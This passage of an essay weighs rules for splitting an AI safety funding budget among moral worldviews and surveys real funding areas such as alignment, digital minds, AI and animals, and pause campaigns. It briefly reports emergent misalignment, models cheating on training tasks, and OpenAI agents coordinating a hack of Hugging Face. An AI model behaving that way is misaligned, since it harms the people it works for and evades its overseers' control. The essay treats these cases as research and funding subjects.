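Only security has a positive score on every view, so the strict screen funds nothing else. The weak screen excludes only alignment, so the foundation needs a second rule to divide the money among security, suffering prevention and present harms. If each view's share goes to the remaining project that scores highest on that view, security gets $50 million, present harms $30 million and suffering prevention $20 million. The views' totals are then 170, 450 and 350. Total utilitarianism controls half the money but has the lowest total, because a view with 20% credence vetoes alignment, the project that scores highest under total utilitarianism.

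If the points mean the same thing on every view, MEC's averages per $1 million are:

alignment: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × (−4) = 5.4

suffering prevention: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5

present harms: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 3

security: 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.

Alignment has the highest average, and with constant returns it stays highest no matter how much the foundation has spent on it. Alignment therefore gets the whole budget, and the result is 400 points worse according to the suffering-focused view than if the foundation had done nothing.

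The proportional split gives the suffering-focused view $20 million, a fifth of the budget. By that view's standards, this spending is worth 200 points and the $50 million spent on alignment is worth −200, so the foundation's net value is zero.

In Kaczmarek and colleagues' moral marketplace, the representatives can try to change this split by trading. Suppose the suffering-focused representative offers to move $1 million from suffering prevention to security if the utilitarian moves $1 million from alignment to security. The utilitarian refuses because it would lose five points. The present-people view would gain two points, and the suffering-focused view would neither gain nor lose.

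No other trade works either. If we multiply the utilitarian points by 1.06 and the present-people points by 1.11, and leave the suffering-focused points unchanged, the total is about 11.1 per $1 million for each of alignment, suffering prevention and present harms, and 9.5 for security. No reallocation can raise this weighted total above what the split already achieves, so if one view gains, another must lose.

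Nash bargaining from "nothing is funded" weights each view's gain by its credence. If the views' totals are T, P and S, a further $1 million for a project with scores t, p and s raises the logarithm of the Nash product by about

0.5t/T + 0.3p/P + 0.2s/S.

At the best allocation, this figure is the same for every project that gets money and no higher for the rest. With totals of 520, 300 and 221, the figure is 0.0100 for alignment, suffering prevention and present harms. It is 0.0086 for security, so security gets nothing.

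This starting point gives the suffering-focused view a right to refuse harmful spending, and its total rises from 0 to 221. The utilitarian total stays at 520, so the compensation comes from the present-people view. Compared with the split, alignment loses only about $2 million, while present harms lose $19 million. The present-people view gives up points because its 500 under the split is high for a view with 30% credence, given that the view with 50% has only 520. Much of that 500 comes from alignment spending that it did not have to fund. Someone who thinks that those who cause a harm should make up for it will find this arrangement odd.

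Leaving aside the weak screen, whose result is open, a different rule is best by each view's standards. MEC is best for the total utilitarian view, the split or the marketplace for the present-people view, and the strict screen for the suffering-focused view. The foundation therefore can't choose the rule with the best results until it decides which view's standards to use.

### A mix that beats the screen for everyone

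Under the strict screen, the foundation spends all $100 million on security, and no view ends up below 300. Every view would prefer a split of $30 million for alignment, $47 million for suffering prevention and $23 million for present harms, which gives totals of 347, 350 and 350. The strict screen rules out this split because it rejects all three projects.

The screen misses this allocation because it tests one grant at a time. The suffering-focused view loses 120 points from the alignment grant but gains 470 from the research it favours. If the foundation applied the strict test to whole portfolios, the mix would pass. Many other portfolios would also pass, including the Nash result, so the foundation would again need a second rule to choose among them.

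The mix also explains why the bargaining rules leave security out. At three points per $1 million, security does less for every view than a suitable combination of projects that some views dislike. The foundation could defend the screen on other grounds, for example that critics will judge each grant separately, or that it doubts it will make the second grant that compensates for the first. These are reasons to distrust the combination, but they don't make security the better use of the money.

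### Putting the budget to a vote

If the foundation uses Newberry and Ord's parliament with 100 seats, the delegates expect a lottery to choose among their favourites. Because returns are constant, the lottery's average results are 520, 500 and 0, the same as the split's. No alternative is better than the lottery for every delegate, so they all vote for their own favourites, and alignment wins the whole budget with 50 votes.

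A Borda vote with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third also picks alignment, by 210 points to 170 for security. The other two projects get 110 each. But if staff add three slightly weaker security projects to the list, and the scale runs from six points to zero, security beats alignment by 470 to 450. Nobody would fund the three additions. They change the result only because every view ranks them just below the original security project and so gives that project extra points.

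This also happens outside invented examples. Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, ran its parliament tool with nine projects and then added one on reducing the worst pest management practices. Davis (2025) reports in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* that the extra project substantially changed the Borda allocation but changed the other rules' results only a little.

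Ranked-choice voting ends in a tie between alignment and present harms, with 50 votes each. Security is eliminated first because no delegate ranks it top. Suffering prevention is eliminated next, and its 20 votes go to present harms, because the suffering-focused delegates score present harms at zero and alignment below zero. Security would be eliminated first even if every delegate rated it almost as highly as their favourite, so ranked-choice voting is a poor way to find common ground.

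### Does the rule matter more than the credences?

Davis found that under the same moral and factual assumptions, at least 75% of the money could go to global health, to animal welfare or to global catastrophic risks, depending on the rule. He suggests that the rule may matter more than the moral views, particularly for someone who spreads their credence over many views.

Suppose the foundation's credence in total utilitarianism falls and the other two views keep their 3:2 ratio. Under the split, each lost percentage point moves $1 million away from alignment. Under MEC, the allocation stays the same as credence in total utilitarianism falls from 50% to 35%, but at 34% the entire budget goes to present harms. A funder using MEC could therefore refine its credences for years without changing its grants, then redirect its whole budget after a tiny change in credence.

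Davis also thinks that someone unsure about both the rules and the moral views would probably not strongly favour any one cause. The foundation could try to act on this by averaging the results of the strict screen, MEC, the split and Nash bargaining. Alignment would get about $50 million, security $25 million, suffering prevention $15 million and present harms $10 million. But the average depends on how the foundation counts rules, the same problem that arises with counting theories. If it decides that the strict screen isn't a serious candidate and averages the other three, alignment gets $66 million and security gets nothing.

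### When common ground gets better

Suppose the foundation finds a security project that scores six points per $1 million under every view, instead of three. That is 60% of the score of each view's favourite. Spending the whole budget on security would then score 600 points under every view, more than the split scores under any of them.

The trade that the utilitarian refused now benefits all three views. If one representative moves $1 million from alignment to security and another moves $1 million from suffering prevention to security, the utilitarian gains one point, the present-people view gains eight and the suffering-focused view gains six.

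| Security's score on every view | Strict screen | MEC | Nash from nothing | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 83 | 44 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 93 | 55 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

The table shows how many millions of dollars security gets. Under both forms of bargaining, security starts to get money at a score of about 3.5, because no mix of the other three projects gives every view more than that. MEC gives it nothing until its score passes 5.4, alignment's average, even though security is acceptable under every view. Between those two scores, the bargaining rules give it tens of millions.

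At a score of six, the marketplace still leaves about $5 million for alignment. If everything went to security, the utilitarian would gain only 80 points over the split, while the present-people view would gain 100 and the suffering-focused view 600. The Nash formula makes these gains somewhat more even by keeping a little alignment spending for the utilitarian, and the totals become 619, 590 and 552.

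That calculation gives the views equal weight in the bargaining. If it used their credences as exponents instead, alignment would keep about $17 million, because credence would count both in the shares and in the bargaining.

The parliament moves further than the marketplace. Its delegates gave security nothing when it scored only three, but now they can agree to spend everything on it, because they all prefer 600 points to the lottery they expect. A Borda vote also switches to security, which gets 200 points to alignment's 180.

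If the foundation could find projects this good, most of the disagreement between the rules would disappear. But it can't make a project popular by choosing a different rule, and staff who know that projects with broad support are easier to approve may be tempted to score that support generously.

### Multiplying one view's scores

Suppose security still scores six, and someone multiplies all the utilitarian scores by 1,000. The projects' ranking under total utilitarianism stays the same, as does the ratio between alignment's score and security's. But alignment's average is now 5,000.4 and security's is 3,003, so MEC moves the entire budget from security to alignment. Raising the utilitarian scores by just over 30% would have had the same effect.

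The original numbers give a result that is almost as fragile. If the foundation halves the utilitarian scores, work on present harms beats alignment by 3 to 2.9 and gets all the money. If it triples the suffering-focused scores instead, suffering prevention wins. MEC can therefore send $100 million to any of three projects, depending on an exchange rate that few people would claim to know to within a factor of three.

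Because of scale invariance, none of these changes affects Nash bargaining from nothing or the marketplace.

If the larger numbers reflect only a change of units, MEC's response to them is a mistake. But if total utilitarianism is right that far more is at stake than the other views recognise, a defender of MEC will say that the budget should reflect those higher stakes. The bargaining rules treat both cases alike because they have no common scale to distinguish them.

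They can also give little weight to a change within one view. Suppose security's score goes back to three and the foundation multiplies only the utilitarian score for alignment by 1,000, perhaps because it has learned that the future could be much larger than it thought. Under total utilitarianism, alignment is now over 3,000 times as good as security, instead of about three times. Nash bargaining from nothing raises alignment from $48 million to $50 million, and the marketplace still gives it $50 million. This is reassuring to anyone who worries that speculative estimates of the far future will take over the budget, but to a total utilitarian it means that an enormous discovery about the stakes moved at most $2 million to alignment.

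### When returns diminish

Constant returns are a strong assumption for $100 million. Research on preventing mass suffering is a small field, and its fortieth million dollars would probably achieve much less than its first. An alternative assumption is that a project's effects, good and bad, grow with the square root of its funding, and that $100 million achieves the same as before. The first $25 million then achieves half as much as the full sum, and security again scores three.

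| Rule | Alignment | Suffering prevention | Present harms | Security | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 300, 300, 300 |
| MEC | 55 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 896, 829, 170 |
| Moral marketplace | 40 | 15 | 27 | 18 | 799, 897, 265 |
| Nash from nothing | 36 | 28 | 15 | 20 | 790, 767, 426 |

Amounts are again in millions of dollars, and rounding means that some rows don't add up to exactly 100.

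MEC now divides the money in proportion to the squares of the projects' averages, so the lower-ranked projects also get some. Alignment's $55 million is close to the 50% credence in total utilitarianism only by coincidence. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that MEC recommends a split proportional to credences only by coincidence, for instance when returns fall at exactly the right rate.

In the marketplace, each representative now spreads its own share, so even without a deal the utilitarian puts about $4 million into security once the next dollar does less good in alignment than in security. A deal also becomes possible, because security helps all three views, but a representative spending alone considers only the benefit to its own view and spends too little on security. By agreeing to contribute together, they raise security spending to $18 million, and every view gains.

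Clatterbuck and colleagues saw the same tendency in their parliament for health budgets, where diminishing returns made every rule's allocation more equal. In their COVID-19 example, the marketplace gave nothing to enforcing mask mandates, which no worldview valued much, but would have given it some money if returns diminished.

Diminishing returns therefore reduce the conflict between concentrating the money and spreading it. Under MEC and the two bargaining rules, alignment now gets between $36 million and $55 million, compared with $48 million to $100 million before. Security gets between $17 million and $20 million under all three, up from nothing. Small errors in the exchange rate also change the allocation less. Halving the utilitarian scores cuts alignment's share under MEC from $55 million to $31 million, whereas without diminishing returns the share would have fallen from the whole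 budget to nothing.

The conflict with the unanimity screens remains. Both versions still reject an alignment grant of any size, because alignment is harmful from the first dollar on the suffering-focused view. The strict screen also looks worse than before, because it puts the whole $100 million into one project even though each further dollar adds less value. All three views do much better under Nash bargaining from nothing.

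Diminishing returns also don't protect the smaller views from a very large difference in scale. If the foundation multiplies the utilitarian scores by 1,000 again, both bargaining results stay the same, but MEC gives about $91 million to alignment, $8 million to security and $1 million to suffering prevention. Protection from present harms, the top priority under a view with 30% credence, gets about $33.

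## AI safety work that a unanimity rule would leave out

Funders choose among many more kinds of AI work than the four in the invented budget, and hardly any of them is clearly good by everyone's standards. A project fails the strict screen if it is merely neutral under any of the four views from the first section, but it fails the weak screen only if it is harmful under one of them.

An objection to a grant can rest on values or on facts. If the objector would still object when everyone accepted the same forecast of what the grant would achieve, the disagreement is moral, and worldview budgets exist to deal with it. If the objection would disappear, the disagreement is factual, and separate budgets are the wrong remedy.

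### Alignment research

People who care a great deal about the far future would fund alignment research before almost anything else. It also appeals to people who care only about those alive today, provided it does not delay AI for long. Coefficient Giving funds much of this work, and a donor who cares only about living people could share its view that the world isn't ready for transformative AI.

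The veto comes from suffering-focused views. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* states the moral premise that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". Someone who accepts this could agree with a total utilitarian about how much a grant lowers the risk of extinction and still object to it, so that part of the dispute is moral. But whether an AI outside human control would cause more suffering than humans would is a factual question, and the answer could lead that person to support the grant.

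Actual suffering-focused donors might not use a veto if they had one. The center says it focuses strongly on cooperation, and much of its research is useful for alignment. The screen still blocks the grant because it depends on how a project scores under a moral theory, not on what the theory's supporters would tolerate.

Most other rules fund alignment. In the invented budget, alignment got all the money under MEC and about half under the proportional split and under both kinds of bargaining. When each adviser has a share of the budget to allocate, a few enthusiasts are enough to get a project funded. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.01 million for PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, and all but $12,000 of that came from the three Freedom Track recommenders.

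### Mass suffering and conflict between AI systems

Someone with a suffering-focused worldview would fund research on AI-caused mass suffering first. A total utilitarian would see a modest gain from it. Someone who counts only people alive today may see no gain, because the worst scenarios could be far in the future, and that is enough for a strict unanimity rule to exclude the research. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) also tends to leave it out, because other work has a higher average score across worldviews.

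The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes two main lines of research, one of which is about the characters, or personas, that language models take on. Further training on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model malicious in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The center collaborated on the original paper about this effect and led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a general trait. Anthropic found that the technique helps against the misalignment that can follow when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks.

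The other line of work is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how two parties negotiate that leave neither worse off, however the original negotiation would have gone. For example, two AI-run armies could agree that if their talks fail, they will simulate the war and accept the simulated result instead of fighting. The center is drafting policies that would make advanced AI systems more likely to bargain in this way, which it plans to propose to AI companies.

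Anyone who worries about misbehaving AI can use the research on personas, whatever they think about astronomical suffering. Apart from fairness, then, one argument for worldview budgets is that people with unusual priorities may investigate questions that others don't. The persona research is only a moderately strong example, because Anthropic was studying inoculation prompting at about the same time.

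The center's own doubts are mostly factual. It studies how its work could backfire, including when trying to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. A project that backfires is bad even by the standards of the worldview it was funded under, and giving that worldview a separate budget can't prevent this.

The center was looking for $400,000 for 2026. Coefficient Giving's grant to the new alignment organisation Resolution is 400 times as large, although it may cover several years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for the center in 2025. Of that, $117,000 came from the imaginary recommender that averages everyone's scores, and the rest came from the Freedom Track. This split suggests that support for the center was wide but mild.

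Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that has funded the center, has much more money. According to its page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Macroscopic Ventures*, it made around $30 million in grants in 2025 for work on conflict, AI welfare and misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people. Its profile on the jobs site Idealist, also titled *Macroscopic Ventures*, says it deploys up to $100 million a year, including investments and its work on animals.

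Macroscopic Ventures also committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on making advanced AI systems better at cooperating. In June 2026 the foundation opened a fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) justifies the fund by citing the risks of a world where millions of AI agents built by different people interact. Almost anyone could accept that reason, which probably helps explain why the work attracts mainstream funders.

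### The welfare of digital minds

A suffering-focused donor has a strong reason to care about digital minds, because conscious AI systems could one day greatly outnumber humans and animals. A total utilitarian has a similar reason. Someone who thinks that only humans matter sees no point in protecting AI systems and may think it harmful. Longview funds this work but warns that "overzealous sympathy for AI models" could block steps to reduce risks, and that people who wrongly believe an AI has moral status could suffer economic and psychological harm.

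Longview argues that the field deserves funding because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is sentient, and legal and political systems are unprepared for the question. It thinks there should be at least ten times as much research on which features are associated with sentience and whether AI systems have them.

Research into whether AI systems can feel might satisfy more views than welfare measures such as letting a model end a conversation. Good evidence that present systems feel nothing would help people who care only about humans, since it would remove a reason to restrict how they use AI. Evidence that these systems suffer would matter to everyone who cares about conscious beings. Longview prefers open-minded research to advocacy, and favours applicants who understand how digital minds relate to catastrophic risks from AI.

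Whether a chatbot feels anything is a factual question, though a hard one, and Open Philanthropy thought ordinary probabilities were appropriate for the same question about animals. Whether a chatbot's feelings would matter if it had any is a moral question, and a worldview budget suits disagreement about that. A moral parliament might also fund work on digital minds if the delegates who care about them compromised on another issue.

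In 2025 the Digital Sentience Consortium, which Longview Philanthropy coordinates, issued the first large-scale funding call for work on AI consciousness, according to *Digital Minds in 2025* (2025). Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* lists Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation Fund as partners, but the Navigation Fund has since handed this work to the Astera Institute. In 2026 Longview offered research fellows $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years.

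### AI's effects on animals

People may ask an AI system which insecticide to spray or what to put on a menu, and the answers can affect enormous numbers of animals. *The state of the AIxAnimals field*, an essay by a fundraiser for animal charities, argues that models should recommend less painful pest control and refuse to help with needless cruelty. The greater danger it describes is that AI could make today's treatment of animals permanent and spread factory farming beyond Earth.

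An animal-inclusive budget would fund work on this. Someone who gives moral weight only to humans would see no gain from it, or a small loss if the software keeps steering them away from chicken. The work therefore fails the strict screen and possibly the weak one.

Jaan Tallinn gives such a person a reason to support it anyway, suggesting that AI systems that show mercy to other species might also treat humans well after humans lose control of them. This is an empirical claim. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change a model's character broadly, but that is not nearly enough to predict how a superintelligence would treat people. A commenter on *Manifund's Falcon Fund*, which announces a new fund for animals and AI, thought that almost no current work in this area was likely to be relevant to superintelligence.

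The announcement also describes a gap between AI safety and animal welfare funding. AI safety grantmakers mostly ignore animals, while animal welfare grantmakers assume that the world in ten years will look much like today's. A funder can therefore have a generous budget for each and still fund no work that covers both, unless someone on the staff takes both subjects seriously.

The sums are small. The main grantmakers pooled $300,000 for a joint call, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned $2–4 million for its 2026 animal welfare round, which isn't limited to AI. The Falcon Fund aimed to raise $2 million and make grants of $25,000 to $150,000 in less than a week. The essay on the field lists only one organisation doing direct work, Compassion in Machine Learning. It tests how models treat animals, and it moved to Mexico to afford its rent. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's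 Freedom Track recommended $83,000 for it, $63,000 of which depended on donations from others. The fund's other tracks recommended nothing for it.

### Campaigns to pause or slow AI

People with the same values can take opposite sides on whether to pause AI. Suppose someone counts only people alive today and accepts Bostrom's estimates of the daily death toll and of how far superintelligence could extend lives. During a five-year pause, about 310 million people, or 3.8% of everyone alive, would die before superintelligence could help them. If the pause would remove all risk of an AI catastrophe, it is worthwhile whenever that risk is above about 3.8%. Someone with these views who puts the risk at 2% should therefore oppose any five-year pause, while someone who puts it at 20% should support a pause that lowers it below about 17%.

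A total utilitarian hardly minds a five-year delay to a future that could last for millions of years. The main question is whether a pause would make extinction less likely, which is also a question of fact. A pause could give safety researchers time to catch up, or it could give the lead to less careful developers. Some objections are moral, though, since a person who puts liberty first might oppose a ban on research even if it would save lives.

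The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025) is working out how to halt the development of superintelligence and is trying to get policymakers to respond to the danger. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition that popular online video creators are promoting, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. It argues that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

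A worldview budget would fund these campaigns only if the staff who run it expect a pause to help. Adviser shares suit them better, because a few convinced recommenders can act alone, as the Freedom Track did when it backed MIRI. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its December 2025 fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, well short of its $6 million goal. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than all the other donations combined.

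Smaller campaigns have had less success getting funding. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded part of AI safety given its urgency. Gates, who founded a grassroots advocacy group, thinks there will probably be only a short time in which to slow AI down and that new money is needed within weeks.

### Harms that AI causes today

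Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, have committed $500 million over five years to Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* says the initiative aims to make sure people have a stake in the future of AI. The foundations support work on jobs, education, democracy, security and the arts.

Anyone who counts only living people has good reason to fund this work. It might even pass the strict screen, because a total utilitarian also cares about living people and would see a small gain, which was set to zero in the invented budget. The work fails the screen if the baseline is the best other use of the money. Even if everyone agreed about the work's effects today, a longtermist would then object that the same grant could do far more for future generations.

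In May 2026 Humanity AI announced more than $18 million in grants, including $500,000 for TechEquity, which tries to hold technology companies accountable for their economic effects, and $500,000 for the Pulitzer Center to help journalists report on AI (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*). The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports €2.4 million of new funding in 2025 and a record 325 proposals.

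Some of this work may also help with later risks. For example, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism got $783,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, with contributions from all three tracks. If good reporting on today's AI makes it easier to govern more powerful systems, a longtermist should rate it more highly. Whether it does is a factual question, which funders wouldn't resolve by setting up a separate budget for present harms.

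An AI safety funder also has less reason to open such a budget when ten foundations already fund the work through Humanity AI. Their commitment averages $100 million a year. That is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, but far more than donors give to work on AI and animals.

### How good the future will be

Forethought, a research group, studies how to make the future better if humanity survives, and calls this work Better Futures. To see why this could matter, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve 20% of the good it could. The expected result is 0.8 × 20% = 16% of the best possible future. Removing all risk of extinction would raise this to 20%, while doubling how well a surviving civilisation does would raise it to 32%.

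A total utilitarian who accepts numbers like these should fund the work, if anyone can find a way to have such an effect. People who count only the living see almost no benefit in a better distant future, so the strict screen rejects it. Suffering-focused donors might prefer it to alignment, because it could improve the future without raising the chance that there is one. But they could consider it harmful if "better" means many more happy beings and some unhappy ones along with them. Forecasts can't settle this disagreement, because it is about the goal itself.

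Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) leaves many of these questions open. The group plans to study how important moral diversity is, whether liberal democracy is enough to reach a near-best future, and whether to leave some decisions to future generations. It also works on problems that could affect people alive now, such as how to guard against someone using AI to seize power.

That mixture may explain why Forethought received funding from all three of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks in 2025, though only $103,000 in total. Forethought was trying to raise $3.9 million, and planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026, or $5.1 million if it could expand. Its work on the distant future fits most naturally in a longtermist budget, where it has to compete with alignment research.

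### What seems to pass

Information security could plausibly win unanimous support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes work with AI companies, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip suppliers on a roadmap to Security Level 5, a standard for resisting the most capable state attackers. Both living people and future generations benefit if criminals and hostile governments can't steal powerful models. Macroscopic Ventures, whose other priorities include AI welfare, lists information security as a way to keep AI from malevolent or fanatical people.

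But if better security makes human extinction less likely, the suffering-focused objection to alignment applies to security too. On that view, security passes only if it prevents more suffering, for instance by keeping AI away from sadistic dictators, than a surviving civilisation might add. An animal advocate has to make a similar estimate, because protecting civilisation also protects factory farms. The three points that security scored on every view in the invented budget therefore depend on a guess about its effects on suffering. A funder that approves security but rejects alignment on these grounds needs evidence that their effects differ.

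Incident investigations have the same problem and others of their own. Coefficient Giving mentions that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped investigate how OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Nearly everyone would find it useful to know what went wrong. But technical details can help attackers, and a frightening report can build support for a pause, which some people would count as harm. An incident register that records only harm to humans may do nothing for animals. The Falcon Fund wants a watchdog to track how factory farms use AI, and adding such cases to a general register could win animal advocates' support.

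Evaluation, which measures what AI systems can do and how they behave, has unusually wide backing. In 2025 METR, which tests the abilities of advanced models, got $548,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with money from all three of the fund's tracks. Only nine of the 88 grants that the fund listed had support from all three, and they totaled $4.3 million, about an eighth of the total. The other 79 would not necessarily fail a unanimity screen, because a track may approve of a project but spend its money on others it prefers.

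Evaluation can also speed up the progress it measures. The Falcon Fund wants animal welfare benchmarks good enough that AI developers will compete to raise their scores. The same kind of competition on coding or mathematics tests makes models more capable. Epoch AI is expanding its benchmarking, so someone who wants a pause could see harm in part of Coefficient Giving's $68 million grant to it, while someone who wants superintelligence soon might see an additional benefit.

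Groups with different worldviews can agree on a statement more easily than on a grant. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has endorsements from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI. A union can sign it to protect jobs, while a pause campaign can sign it to prevent extinction. But they might disagree over whether to fund a particular project. People who think AI systems should eventually have some power of their own would not sign the declaration.

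### Moral objections and factual ones

The table separates objections that would remain if everyone agreed on the facts from questions that evidence could help to answer.

| Work | Moral objection | Factual question |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Happiness in the future can't make up for extreme suffering | Would uncontrolled AI cause more suffering than humans? |
| Mass suffering and conflict | Only people alive now count | Could the work backfire? |
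| Digital minds | Only humans count | Do AI systems feel anything? |
| Animals and AI | Only humans count | Will today's work influence later AI systems? |
| Pausing AI | Banning research violates people's freedom | How high is the risk, and would a pause lower it? |
| Present harms | The money should go to future generations | Does the work also help govern later AI? |
| Better Futures | Only people alive now count | Can anyone steer the distant future? |

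Only the moral objections to alignment and pausing are that the work does harm. Most of the others come from indifference, which blocks a project under the strict screen but not under the weak one. The weak screen would therefore admit much of this work, as long as it has no harmful side effects. But it wouldn't provide any money, since a longtermist funder could approve of research on animals and still spend everything on alignment. A worldview budget solves both the approval problem and the funding problem.

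Separate budgets are least useful for the dispute about pausing AI. Suppose two grantmakers count only living people, and one puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% while the other puts it at 20%. Separate budgets could leave them funding opposite campaigns, but if each trusts the other's judgement as much as their own, they can settle on the average, 11%. By the earlier arithmetic, both should then support a five-year pause if they expect it to bring the risk below about 7.5%. They may also disagree about how much a pause would reduce the risk, but they can look for evidence together.

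Disagreements about method are harder to classify. Some donors prefer to fund work on present harms because they distrust all forecasts about superintelligence. Open Philanthropy was willing to give a budget to people who reject a whole way of reasoning, and a funder that does the same has to check whether these donors distrust long-range forecasts in general. If they reject forecasts of an AI catastrophe but rely on forecasts that AI will stay much as it is, their disagreement with longtermists is about evidence.

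## Grants that one worldview counts as harmful

A funder that gives each worldview its own budget will sometimes pay for work that some of its own staff regard as damaging. How serious this is depends on how the grants conflict.

Many grants conflict only because they compete for money. A grant to train journalists who cover AI leaves less for campaigns to free hens from cages, but it doesn't harm hens directly. Other grants may do harm as a side effect. Alignment research could help people build AI that faithfully does what they want, and because most people eat meat, that AI could keep factory farms running for centuries. Some grants work directly against each other, as when one team funds efforts to slow AI down and another funds efforts to bring its benefits sooner. This could happen at Coefficient Giving, since people who hold its catastrophic risk worldview could easily disagree with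 people who hold its technological progress worldview about how fast AI should advance.

Splitting the budget between worldviews permits all of these grants, because each one only has to be good by the standards of the worldview whose share funds it. The strict screen rejects any grant that is worthless or harmful on some view. The weak screen permits grants that merely compete, as long as they are compared with doing nothing, and rejects the rest.

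### Would aligned AI be bad for animals?

*Animals and Longtermism* (Horta and Rozas, 2024) argues that longtermists should care about the future of all sentient beings, and that indifference to animals could lead people to use more of them as resources and treat them worse. *I used to think aligned ASI would be good* describes how aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI) might contribute to this. If developers build values into an ASI, today's attitudes to animals could become permanent. If they instead build one that obeys its owners and lets them change its goals, the animals' fate depends on the owners. The essay expresses hope for a way around this dilemma but doesn't identify one.

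Others are less worried. In *What could AI mean for animals?*, Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on farm animals, doubts that people will take factory farms into space, because the farms would be a cumbersome way to feed a colony and the colonists might be digital beings who need no food. He is also unsure that advanced AI will lock anything in while humans remain in control. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* argues that factory farming is very unlikely to last into the far future, because people will probably be able to grow delicious meat without using sentient animals.

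This is mostly a dispute about facts, so the AI and animal teams at one foundation should try to agree on the probability that aligned AI would be good for animals before they negotiate over money. Agreeing might not end the conflict. *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, a post from March 2026, starts from a rough guess that AI aligned with humans has an 80% chance of being good for animals. If the bad outcome were more than four times as bad as the good one is good, the expected effect on animals would still be negative. Whether alignment research helps or harms animals also depends on what an unaligned AI would do with them, which nobody knows.

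### Compromises and trades

Teams with separate budgets can sometimes do better by making a deal. In a compromise, they pool money for a project that is neither team's favourite. Suppose two teams have equal budgets and returns don't diminish. By one team's standards, a dollar spent on its own favourite is worth a, and a dollar spent on the other team's favourite is worth o. If both dollars go to a shared project worth s, the team gets 2s instead of a + o. It gains from the deal when

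s > (a + o)/2.

The table applies this to a team that scores its own favourite at 10.

| Conflict with the other team's favourite | Score of that project | What the shared project has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Competes for money only | 0 | 5 |
| Has a harmful side effect | −4 | 3 |
| Cancels out the team's own work | −10 | 0 |

The first row gives a rule of thumb for teams that have equal budgets and don't care about each other's favourite project. The shared project has to be at least half as good as each team's own favourite. If returns diminish, it has to be better than that, because it receives twice as much money as either favourite would. With unequal budgets, the threshold differs between teams. If one team has $80 million and the other has $20 million, the shared project has to be at least 80% as good as the richer team's favourite but only 20% as good as the poorer team's.

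Few projects are likely to be both half as good as the best AI safety work by the AI team's standards and half as good as the best animal work by the animal team's. One candidate is research on how to give AI systems values that survive further training. The AI team would want this research in order to keep models from turning against people, and the animal team could use the same methods to make models take animal suffering seriously.

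Alignment research in general might even qualify. The March 2026 post builds on a September 2025 argument that work on AI and animals should do more good per dollar than general AI safety work because it gets much less money. But the cost-effectiveness model found only a small and very uncertain advantage for work on AI and animals. If that is right, an animal team choosing only between AI projects would lose little by supporting general alignment. The team might still think cage-free campaigns are better than either kind of AI work.

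Deals are easiest in the bottom row of the table. Suppose one team spends $10 million on a campaign to pause AI and another spends $10 million opposing any pause. If the two campaigns cancel out, both teams would gain by moving the money to anything they both like even slightly, such as better information security. Kaczmarek and colleagues' example of fertility and contraception programmes had the same structure. But real campaigns seldom cancel out exactly, and a team that expects to win has less reason to give up its campaign.

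Teams can also trade over a single grant. Suppose a science team is choosing between AI tools for breeding chickens and AI tools for breeding crops, which it scores at 10 and 9. An animal team scores them at −20 and 0. The animal team can gain a lot by offering the science team something it values at more than one point in return for picking the crop tools. Such a trade works only when the team that objects cares more about the choice than the team that makes it.

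### Offsets

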